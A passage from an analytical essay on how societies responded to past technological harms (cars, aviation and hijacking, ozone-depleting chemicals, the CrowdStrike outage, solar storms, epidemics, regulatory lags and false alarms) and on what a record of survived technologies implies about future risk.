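In Barcelona, 60 percent of people lived within 600 metres of a metro station. Bertaud calculated that Atlanta would need about 2,800 new stations and 3,400 kilometres of track to match that. No city could afford this for so few passengers per station, so Atlanta's dependence on cars is close to literally irreversible. Electric cars reduce the pollution but don't shorten the distance to work or school.

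Individual streets are much easier to fix. Seoul demolished an elevated highway in the early 2000s and restored the stream beneath it in about two years. Dutch cities were filling up with cars until protests in the 1970s over children killed in traffic helped persuade councils to build cycle paths. These cities had an advantage over Atlanta because most of their old, compact centres were still standing. Many people like living in a large house with a garden, so some of what planners see as damage is a benefit to residents.

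### Leaked data

In 2015 the American government admitted that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel records. Those people cannot get new fingerprints the way they could get a new bank card. Even if the police catch a thief who has copied a file, the owner cannot confirm that every copy is gone.

Genetic data raises a further problem because relatives share it. In 2023 attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at the DNA-testing company 23andMe. They then used a feature for finding relatives to get information about 6.9 million people, nearly 500 for each account. In most cases they got names, ancestry and family connections rather than full genetic data. But a person's DNA stays the same for life, and each child inherits half of it, so a leak of the full data could affect people not yet born.

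These leaks are irreversible, but governments and companies can limit what anyone gains from them. Since 2008 American law has barred employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, though it does not cover life insurance. If a bank stops accepting a Social Security number as proof of identity, a stolen number becomes less useful. Such limits are a form of resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and they work against fraud, but they do little for someone whose therapy notes or HIV status a stranger has posted online.

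### How close did any of them come to ending civilization?

None of these harms has caused an irreversible collapse of civilization, but if one had, nobody would be here to write the history. Whether climate change will cause one is less certain, because it is still under way. Warming of 2.6°C would do enormous damage, but that is different from a collapse with no recovery. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had paid too little attention to whether more extreme warming could cause such a collapse.

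The damage to the ozone layer could have been much worse. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and summer sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. People would surely have responded long before then, but the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, so the damage would have continued for generations after production stopped.

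Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that "mankind has been extremely lucky" to escape something worse. Chlorine in the stratosphere is mostly bound up in harmless compounds, and it does its worst damage only where icy clouds release it. Bromine escapes from such compounds easily, and Crutzen estimated that it was almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone than chlorine, atom for atom. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

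Crutzen did not claim that such a hole would have ended civilization, and we cannot test what it would have done. Bromine is also scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, which made it a less likely choice for household refrigerators. But protecting the ozone layer played no part in the choice of chlorine, because before the 1970s nobody knew that either element could harm it.

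## Which harms came in a single event?

Warming and ozone loss build up over decades, so even a late response can prevent some of the damage. A single-event harm does much of its damage at once. One way to measure this is the largest event's share of all deaths from the harm over a given period:

concentration = deaths in the largest event ÷ all deaths

American road deaths are close to one extreme, where harm is spread across many small events. FHWA counts 805,994 deaths from 1992 to 2011, or about 23 every five hours. The worst crash of those years, a 2005 bus fire in Texas, killed 23 people who were leaving a nursing home ahead of Hurricane Rita.

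Over the same twenty years, the NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports* list 1,631 deaths involving American airlines. The total includes the 265 people aboard the four aircraft hijacked on September 11, 2001, but not those killed on the ground. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *Institutional Backgrounder* (2023) puts the death toll of the attacks at 2,977, excluding the 19 hijackers. The next largest event was an American Airlines crash in Queens, New York, two months later, which killed 265 people, five of them on the ground.

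| United States, 1992–2011 | All deaths | Largest event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 805,994 | 23 | 0.003% |
| Airlines, without September 11 | 1,366 | 265 | 19% |
| Airlines, with September 11 | 4,343 | 2,977 | 69% |

The last row treats the four hijackings as one event because they were one plot. The share also depends on what counts as aviation. Private flying kills several hundred Americans a year, mostly a few at a time. Including those deaths and deaths in air taxis lowers September 11's share of aviation deaths between 1999 and 2015 to about 23 percent, based on the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Distribution of Transportation Fatalities by Mode*.

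When one event accounts for a high share of deaths, that can be a sign of safety. Worldwide, 394 people died aboard airliners in 2025, according to IATA (2026). One Air India crash accounted for 241 of them in IATA's figures, or 61 percent, because there were few other fatal accidents. American road deaths outnumbered airline deaths 186 to 1 between 1992 and 2011, even with September 11 included. Harm concentrated in a few events isn't necessarily greater, but it gives people fewer chances to learn.

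### Hijacking and September 11

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers targeted more than 130 American airliners. Many wanted to go to Cuba, and others wanted a ransom. Hijacking was so common that some airlines put charts of the Caribbean in every cockpit. Airlines told their crews to comply, because hijackers who got what they wanted usually let everyone go, while a fight in the cockpit could kill everyone on board.

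The airlines resisted screening all passengers because they feared it would drive customers away. After three hijackers threatened in November 1972 to crash a Southern Airways jet into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the FAA required airlines to screen every passenger and search hand luggage from January 5, 1973. Hijacking attempts in the United States fell from about 30 in 1972 to one or two in 1973. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without screening, and with hijackers no more likely to be caught than in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings by the end of 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place. An agreement with Cuba in February 1973 to return or punish hijackers probably also helped.

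Screening kept most guns off aircraft, but the Oak Ridge threat had also shown that a hijacker might use the aircraft itself as a weapon. That part of the warning had much less influence. By September 2001, nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner for more than ten years, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem* reports that the FAA still planned to negotiate with hijackers and did not require hardened cockpit doors. Officials had considered the threat of suicide hijackings as early as 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, but they thought it unlikely and concentrated on explosives. An FAA spokesperson nevertheless told reporters that nobody had contemplated such attacks.

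The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* describes how these assumptions affected the response. A computer system or airline staff selected ten of the 19 hijackers for extra scrutiny, but this affected only their checked bags. Flight attendants had learned to communicate with the cockpit during a hijacking, which was no use once the hijackers were flying the plane. Military procedures assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and that there would be time to get approval from senior officials. They then called for a fighter to follow discreetly, five miles behind.

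The hijackers tried to exploit passengers' old habit of complying. On the first aircraft, one of them said everything would be okay if nobody moved. On United Flight 93, another said the plane was going back to the airport. Both messages went to air traffic controllers, probably because the hijackers did not know how to work the radio, and the passengers apparently heard neither. Even without these assurances, people on board had good reason to stay in their seats, since cooperating with hijackers had usually saved lives.

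Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42 a.m., more than 25 minutes late. A United dispatcher's warning reached the cockpit at 9:24, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28. At least ten passengers and two crew members then made phone calls, and several learned that aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. One caller said they voted on whether to fight back. They rushed the cockpit at 9:57, and the hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

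Within 29 minutes of the hijacking, the passengers on United Flight 93 had abandoned three decades of standard advice to cooperate with hijackers. They weren't necessarily braver than the people on the other three flights hijacked on September 11, 2001, but they knew about the first two crashes, which were precursor incidents for them.

The FAA then required American airliners to have reinforced, locked cockpit doors by April 2003. No hijacker has used an American airliner as a weapon since. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. Those figures depend on guesses about how many attacks would otherwise have happened. Passengers' new readiness to fight may also have helped as much as the doors or the marshals. In December 2001, for example, passengers and crew overpowered a man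 trying to light a bomb in his shoe.

The doors also created a new danger. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Fear of flying did further harm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that almost 1,600 more Americans died on the roads in the year after September 11 because people drove instead of flying, more than six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

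### Bombing from the air

On the night of March 9, 1945, 279 American B-29 bombers dropped incendiary bombs on eastern Tokyo. The fires burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed around 100,000 people, though nobody knows the exact number. In the five years to 2025, an average of 198 people a year died aboard the world's airliners, according to IATA. At that rate, airline accidents would take about five centuries to kill 100,000 people.

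Governments had seen this danger unusually early. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, a peace conference at The Hague agreed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers rejected its renewal in 1907, and a code for air warfare drafted in 1923 never came into force.

There were many precursor incidents, including the German bombing of Guernica in 1937 and a British raid on Hamburg in July 1943 that started a firestorm. But the attackers learned from them too. In 1943 the US Army built copies of Japanese and German houses in the Utah desert to find out which bombs burned them best. The engineers used much the same methods that accident investigators use to prevent deaths, but their aim was to kill more people.

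Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, but an account of whether societies brought the harms of flight under control should include bombing. Civil and military aviation shared factories, engineers and research, and Boeing developed an airliner, the Stratocruiser, from the B-29 bomber. The worst harm from aircraft came four decades after their invention, when governments had every chance to know what bombing did to cities. Excluding bombing makes sense if the question is only whether it is safe to board an airliner, because armies destroyed cities long before they had aircraft and no airline regulator could have stopped the raid on Tokyo.

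No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids treating a whole city as a single target. This is progress of a kind, but it depends on treaties and fear of retaliation, and the United States has never ratified the 1977 addition.

### The CrowdStrike update

Blackouts and the NotPetya attack hurt many people at once because they all depended on the same system. The same thing can happen by accident. Shortly after 4 a.m. UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file to help their computers detect new kinds of attack. The file made the company's program check a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20. The program read memory it should not have touched and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, Windows crashed too. Earlier files had not used the 21st item, so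 the fault had passed the company's tests.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

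The repair was simple but slow. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they often had to type in a 48-digit key first. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online by July 25. The data was still there once Windows could start, whereas NotPetya had destroyed data.

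CrowdStrike now releases updates of this kind in stages. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A staged release is an easy way to make a software fault show up in a small incident before it causes a large one, but no one can do the same with a solar storm.

### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it causes a magnetic storm, in which the planet's changing magnetic field drives electric currents through the ground and long wires. On September 1 and 2, 1859, the largest such storm on record gave telegraph operators shocks and set paper on fire in some offices. Operators between Boston and Portland, Maine, disconnected their batteries and sent messages using only the current from the storm.

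Power grids are more vulnerable than telegraphs. Suppose a storm produces 2 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line, and the whole circuit, including the ground, has a resistance of 4 ohms. The extra current is

(2 × 200) / 4 = 100 amperes

This current changes direction so slowly that it affects a transformer, which is built for alternating current, almost as direct current would. It magnetizes the transformer's iron core beyond its limit. The transformer then heats up and absorbs large amounts of reactive power, which lowers the voltage across the grid.

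On March 13, 1989, a geomagnetic storm shut off seven devices that supported the voltage on Quebec's grid. The grid collapsed in about a minute and a half, and six million people lost power for around nine hours. Quebec was especially exposed because its power lines are very long and the rock beneath them conducts electricity poorly, so current flows more easily through the lines. Its power company changed the settings that had disconnected the devices and installed equipment that blocks direct current on the lines. In the United States, federal regulators took until 2016, 27 years after the blackout, to approve a standard requiring grid companies to assess their vulnerability to such storms.

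Experts disagree about how much damage a storm as large as the one in 1859 would do today. A 2008 report from the US National Research Council included an estimate by the engineer John Kappenman that a repeat of a great storm in May 1921 could threaten more than 350 large transformers and leave 130 million Americans without power. Another estimate in the report put the cost of a severe storm at $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, with recovery taking four to ten years. Most large transformers are custom-built, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

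NERC, which writes American grid standards, concluded in 2012 that the most likely worst case was a voltage collapse like Quebec's, without widespread destruction of transformers. The disagreement is largely about whether transformers would have time to overheat. That takes several minutes, but the strongest currents may last only a minute or two, and if the grid collapses first, the transformers are disconnected and protected. NERC's critics could point out that power companies would have had to pay for extra protection. But the 1989 storm mostly supports NERC's conclusion, since it ruined few transformers, the best known at a nuclear plant in New Jersey. That storm was weaker than the one in 1859, so it can't settle the disagreement.

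Estimates of how often to expect such a storm differ even more. In 2012, Pete Riley put the chance of a storm like the one in 1859 at about 12 percent over the following decade, or roughly one every 80 years. In 2019, David Moriña and colleagues put the chance over a decade at between 0.46 and 1.88 percent, or one every 500 to 2,200 years. Both had to extrapolate from a record with very few great storms.

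In July 2012 a cloud that might have caused a storm of that size crossed the Earth's orbit but missed the planet. The storm that hit in May 2024 was the strongest in two decades. Satellite navigation failed on some farmers' tractors, but the major grids kept working.

### Air travel and epidemics

Aircraft can also carry an infection to another continent before the traveller feels ill. Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing showed in 2013 that the spread of an epidemic makes more sense if distance depends on traffic and not on kilometres. Their measure of the distance from one place to another is

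d = 1 − ln P

where P is the share of travellers leaving the first place who go to the second. If a tenth of them go there, the distance is 3.3. If only one in a thousand does, it is 7.9, even if the two places are neighbours. For SARS in 2003 and the influenza pandemic of 2009, this measure predicted when the disease would arrive in each country much better than distance on a map.

In early 2020, Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues used a model of world travel to estimate how travel restrictions had affected the spread of COVID-19. China closed off Wuhan on January 23, but infected people had already travelled to other Chinese cities, so the closure delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days. It had more effect abroad, cutting the number of cases that reached other countries by nearly 80 percent until mid-February. Even a 90 percent cut in travel to and from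 mainland China would have made only a modest difference unless people also reduced transmission by at least half.

The reason is exponential growth. If cases at the source double every four days, blocking 90 percent of infected travellers delays their arrivals by about

4 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 days

because by then the source has ten times as many cases. Blocking 99 percent gains only another 13 days. That time is valuable if a country uses it to prepare. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, quarantined arrivals and stopped transmission at home, and had no overall increase in deaths over the first two years of the pandemic. Few countries acted that early or had the sea to help them.

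The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Nobody can say how many of those deaths to attribute to aviation. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people when there were almost no passenger flights, so ships and trains would probably have spread COVID-19 too. But they would have spread it more slowly, which might have allowed more time to develop vaccines.

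### Warnings and recovery

Quebec's 1989 blackout was one of the more useful precursor incidents. It lasted hours, its cause was clear, and the company that had to pay for repairs could also prevent a repeat. SARS was similarly useful to some governments. Air travellers carried the disease from a Hong Kong hotel to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam, but it killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. Taiwan then built up its border checks and quarantine system, and used both within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan. In other countries, as with hijacking, experience of one threat gave false confidence about another. They fell back on checking passengers' temperatures, which suited SARS because people mostly passed it on once they were clearly ill. For COVID-19, Billy Quilty and colleagues estimated in 2020 that airport screening would miss 46 percent of infected travellers.

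Other warnings had little effect. In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and French officials suspected that they meant to crash it in Paris. Commandos stormed the plane in Marseille and rescued the remaining passengers and crew. American cockpit doors stayed as they were, which fits the research on how people respond to near misses. In April 2010, a faulty update from another security company, McAfee, made many Windows computers restart repeatedly. McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, George Kurtz, went on to found and run CrowdStrike.

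Societies recovered from all of these events. American airlines were carrying more passengers by 2004 than before September 11, and world air traffic passed its pre-pandemic level in 2024. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most Japanese cities had returned to their former place in the national ranking of city sizes within about 15 years of the bombing of Japan, though Hiroshima and Nagasaki took somewhat longer.

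## What did the harms that were brought under control have in common?

Car deaths were obvious for decades before manufacturers had to make cars safer, whereas governments began to restrict CFCs before anyone had measured the damage. The table compares such cases by adjustment lag, and its last column gives the lag under another reasonable choice of dates.

| Harm | First clear evidence | First effective measure | Large fall in harm | Lag (years) | Lag with other dates |
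|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crashes (DC-10 door) | 1972 | 1974 | 1974 | 2 | 37 |
| Leaded petrol | 1965 | 1976 | 1980 | 11 | 51 |
| PCBs | 1966 | 1977 | Incomplete | 11 | 40 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | Ozone recovery expected 2040–2066 | 13 | 4 |
| Computer worms | 1988 | 2004 | After 2004 | 16 | 3 |
| Household shock and fire | 1881 | 1897 | Shock deaths by 1990, fires unclear | 16 | 86 |
| Road crashes | 1955 | 1984 | 1989 | 29 | 61 |
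| Carbon dioxide | 1965 | None yet | None yet | 61 so far | 34 so far |

Airline crashes have many causes, each with its own lag between an accident and a required fix. In the DC-10 row, the lag runs from the accident over Windsor to the FAA's order after the Paris crash. For mid-air collisions, it runs from the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon to the end of 1993, the deadline for large American airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment.

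The 29-year lag for road crashes runs from 1955, when researchers at Cornell had good evidence of how car interiors injured people, to 1984, when a state first required people to wear seat belts. The lag would be only 13 years if it ended with the federal standards of 1968, but most people still didn't wear their belts then. It would be 61 years if it started with the Cincinnati petition of 1923.

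In the household row, the lag runs from an insurer's count of fires in textile mills to the first national wiring code, though there are no national figures on how many fires the code prevented. Protection against electric shock took much longer, with 86 years between John Feeks's death in 1889 and the code's 1975 requirement for ground-fault interrupters in bathrooms. For worms, the lag runs from the Morris worm to 2004, when Windows began turning on its firewall by default, but it is only three years if counted from Code Red in 2001.

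In the table, the period for leaded petrol runs from Clair Patterson's measurements to the court ruling that upheld federal limits. Starting from the Surgeon General's conference in 1925 would add 40 years. The period for PCBs runs from Sören Jensen's discovery of them in wildlife to the end of American production. Starting from Cecil Drinker's 1937 warning about liver damage would bring the total to 40 years.

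The CFC row runs from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans only four years after the paper. The carbon dioxide row starts with the warning from President Johnson's advisers. Even if the count starts with the 1992 climate treaty, 34 years have passed and total emissions are still rising.

The table shows that quick responses were rare. With the main dates, only one lag is shorter than a decade, and it took the Paris crash to prompt that response. The table can't show that one harm got a response a few years sooner than another, because the choice of dates often affects the lags more than the differences between harms do.

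### What shortened the lag

Five conditions, each with exceptions, seem to help bring a harm under control: the injury is quick and visible, people can trace its cause, it happens often, someone with the power to act has to pay for it, and there is a cheap substitute.

Some of these harms were easy to see, but visibility was neither necessary nor enough for authorities to address the cause. When a cargo door tears off in flight, people can tell that something is wrong without a statistical study. Road crashes were just as visible, yet for decades the authorities blamed pedestrians and drivers instead of the car. With CFCs, which nobody could see, governments acted on the basis of a chemical theory.

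Knowing the cause didn't guarantee a remedy either. Programmers understood in 1988 how the Morris worm had used a buffer overflow, yet worms were still exploiting the same kind of flaw in 2004. Repeated small incidents helped when people treated them as evidence of a larger problem, as Microsoft eventually did after several worms in a few years. But around Washington's airport, thousands of close approaches between aircraft came to seem routine.

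Fire insurers wrote wiring rules because they were paying for the fires. The companies hit by the NotPetya cyberattack also paid heavily, but many had not installed a fix that had been available for months, apparently because they did not expect an attack.

A substitute has to suit whoever decides whether to use it. Replacing CFCs in spray cans was fairly easy, and American companies did it quickly. Alcohol worked as well as lead in petrol and experts considered it cleaner, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), but it offered Ethyl less profit.

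It also helped when only a few companies had to change. Microsoft could protect millions of computers with one update, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But Ethyl's dominance of leaded petrol had the opposite effect, because it helped the company control the research.

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these five conditions, which can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Most of the conditions are absent for carbon dioxide, although solar and wind power are now cheap substitutes for many uses of fossil fuel.

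### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In his view, control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only after companies have deployed a technology widely and people depend on it.

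CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma, since nobody in 1928 knew enough about the stratosphere to foresee the danger. Atlanta's dependence on cars fits the second half. A more recent example is a preservative in car tyres that turns into 6PPD-quinone, a chemical that kills salmon. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (2026) compares it with three other cases of chemical damage to wildlife, including pesticides that harmed birds. The delay between the first signs of damage and effective regulation ranged from years to several decades. The safety tests of the time did not predict the damage in any of the four cases.

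Both halves of the dilemma apply to PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" used in non-stick pans and many other products. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (2026) reports four reasons why governments have done so little about them:

- Authorities long relied on voluntary action by industry.
- They had no accepted way to regulate thousands of related chemicals as a group.
- They looked for "significant risks", which appear only after years of heavy use.
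- By then, manufacturers depended on PFAS in a great many products.

Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's account less well. The government received a warning in 1922, when changing course would have been easy, and it later remained ignorant partly because it chose to leave the research to the industry.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling say later writers have neglected (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that still work when people make mistakes, and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A system made of many small units is usually easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones. Like these remedies, CrowdStrike's staged updates don't require anyone to predict which harm will occur.

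### When disasters change policy

Many of the measures in the table followed a disaster. Political scientists use the term "focusing event", which John Kingdon introduced in 1984, for a disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that affect a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. A standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

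*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single event usually doesn't create an opportunity for new policy, whereas repeated experience of the same problem can. For example, regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash. But school shootings get enormous attention and often lead to no new law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

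A new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone has learned much from it. DeLeo and colleagues note that many post-disaster laws simply give more money to existing programmes. The steamboat law that followed the *Moselle* explosion changed little. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a 2019 conference draft, Birkland calls his own earlier theory "at best incomplete". He had suggested that disasters help people learn about the real problem, but people can also use a disaster to promote a policy they already favoured.

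Learning from one disaster can leave a country less prepared for another. After September 11, the United States focused on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. Birkland's research found that this shift weakened the government's ability to cope with Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*.

The theory works poorly for slow harms, which rarely cause a sudden shock. No single event showed that coal particles were shortening lives, for example. The ozone hole was unusual because, although the damage had built up over years, the news broke suddenly and the public could easily picture a hole. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the hole.

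### Warnings that authorities ignored

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two collections of cases in which warnings came long before action. For the 2001 volume, the agency asked the author of each case to start with the date of the first credible scientific warning, which often makes delays look longer than if they were counted from firm proof. *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. It also suggests that governments hesitate because prevention has a definite cost that particular people must pay soon, while the harm from doing nothing is vague, spread out and usually later.

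The 14 cases in the first volume were all "false negatives", in which a warning proved right and the authorities had not acted on it, so they are not a representative sample of warnings. For the second volume, editors and advisers chose the topics and recruited authors who had already studied them. According to PreventionWeb, five of that volume's stories also illustrate the benefits of a quick response. The two volumes show convincingly that authorities have ignored warnings that were right, but they can't show how often warnings turn out to be right.

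### Counting false alarms

For the first volume, the agency's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume therefore included Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review of 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

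| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | PCBs |
| Regulators had not acted | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The critics' lists also included ozone loss and global warming, both of which Hansen and Tickner classed as real. But their low count of false alarms depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If all 32 proved harmless and regulators had acted on each, the share of false alarms would rise from 4/88, or about 5 percent, to

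(4 + 32) / 88 ≈ 41 percent

Neither figure measures how often regulation in general is mistaken, because the 88 cases came from critics' complaints. Some of the unsettled cases have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the criteria in the original version of the review, published earlier that year, could classify nonexistent risks as real. For example, a statistical association could be treated as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

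Their definition also leaves out the harm done by alarms that never led to regulation. Many British parents did not give their children the MMR vaccine because of the false claim that it caused autism, even though health authorities kept recommending it. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, raised this harm in an article published by the Cambridge Network, but wrongly said that the review had classed the MMR case as unsettled.

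Even when everyone agrees that an alarm was false, acting on it could have been reasonable at the time. In early 1976, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by that December, when officials stopped the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and later paid $83 million in compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

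### The cost of caution about nuclear power

The most damaging alleged false alarm concerned nuclear power. Critics blame excessive fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for the long halt in new American reactor orders, which left the country more dependent on coal and gas. Hansen and Tickner reply that the government never imposed a ban, that a major accident was a real possibility, and that orders had already collapsed for economic reasons. By late 1975, power companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. The timing supports their argument, but stricter safety rules were also one reason reactors became more expensive, so the timing doesn't show that caution did little harm.

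The cost could be large because of what replaced the reactors. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause

7.9 × 24.5 ≈ 190 deaths a year

Cleaner coal plants would cause fewer deaths, and gas or wind fewer still.

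In Germany, the government did order the closures, shutting eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Fukushima was a focusing event for Germany, but the resulting policy probably caused deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from the extra air pollution.

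Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage because governments can quickly notice and correct excessive regulation. That was true of the swine flu programme, which lasted less than a year. It is much less true of nuclear power, because deaths caused by closing a reactor aren't recorded as such, and engineers can't easily restart a reactor they have begun to dismantle.

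## Can a record of survivable technologies show that the next one will be survivable?

Cars, electricity, aviation and the internet have together done enormous harm, some of which will last for centuries, but none of them has destroyed civilization. How strongly this suggests that civilization will survive the next major technology depends first on the reference class, the set of past cases used to make the prediction.

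### Which technologies to count

Economists disagree about which technologies belong on a list with these four. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, report that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while others accept many more. They favour a longer list. Their six criteria include having no close substitutes, having applications across the economy and making further inventions possible. They admit the boundary is fuzzy, because a technology becomes general-purpose gradually. The computer, for example, clearly didn't qualify in 1950 but clearly did by 1990.

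A list drawn up this way is partly a list of successes. A technology gets onto it only after spreading for decades, so the list would exclude any invention that governments banned early or that people gave up because it was too dangerous. That omission matters little in a study of economic growth but a great deal in a study of danger.

Nuclear weapons, for example, don't meet the criteria. The case for including them anyway is that no other invention has come so close to causing the kind of catastrophe in question. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, but the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller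 believed the risk had always been very low. The case against including nuclear weapons is that engineers built them to destroy cities and only nine countries have them, so they may be a poor guide to a product that companies sell to everyone.

Engineered pathogens are harder to leave out of the record. Bekar and his co-authors count biotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology, and an engineered virus is one possible use of it, just as bombing is one use of aircraft. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that researchers once accidentally made mousepox, a disease of mice, far more lethal. Later versions killed even vaccinated mice. Nielsen worries that someone could do the same to human smallpox. The main argument against counting engineered pathogens as a technology that humanity has survived is that it is much too early to say.

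Asbestos was in walls, ships and car brakes around the world, and the World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year. It belongs in the class if the question is how well societies respond to warnings, since the first clear warning came in 1898. But it is a material with substitutes, and it never threatened civilization. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) mentions it alongside leaded petrol as something a government can ban without restricting basic research.

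### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that every technology in the class has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe from which civilization never recovers. The chance that n technologies all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for close approaches near Washington's airport. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

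(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the four usual examples, that gives

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four cases without a catastrophe can't rule out a chance as high as 53 percent, but they don't show that the chance is that high. If each major technology had a 50 percent chance of ending civilization, people would still get through four of them one time in sixteen.

The bound depends heavily on which technologies we count. *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 that transformed societies over the past 10,000 years, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. At the other extreme, someone could count every invention with an American patent.

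| Reference class | Clean cases | Upper bound per technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, electricity, aviation, internet | 4 | 53% |
| The same four plus nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and asbestos | 7 | 35% |
| Transforming technologies since the start of farming | 24 | 12% |
| American patents | Over 12 million | Under 1 in 4 million |

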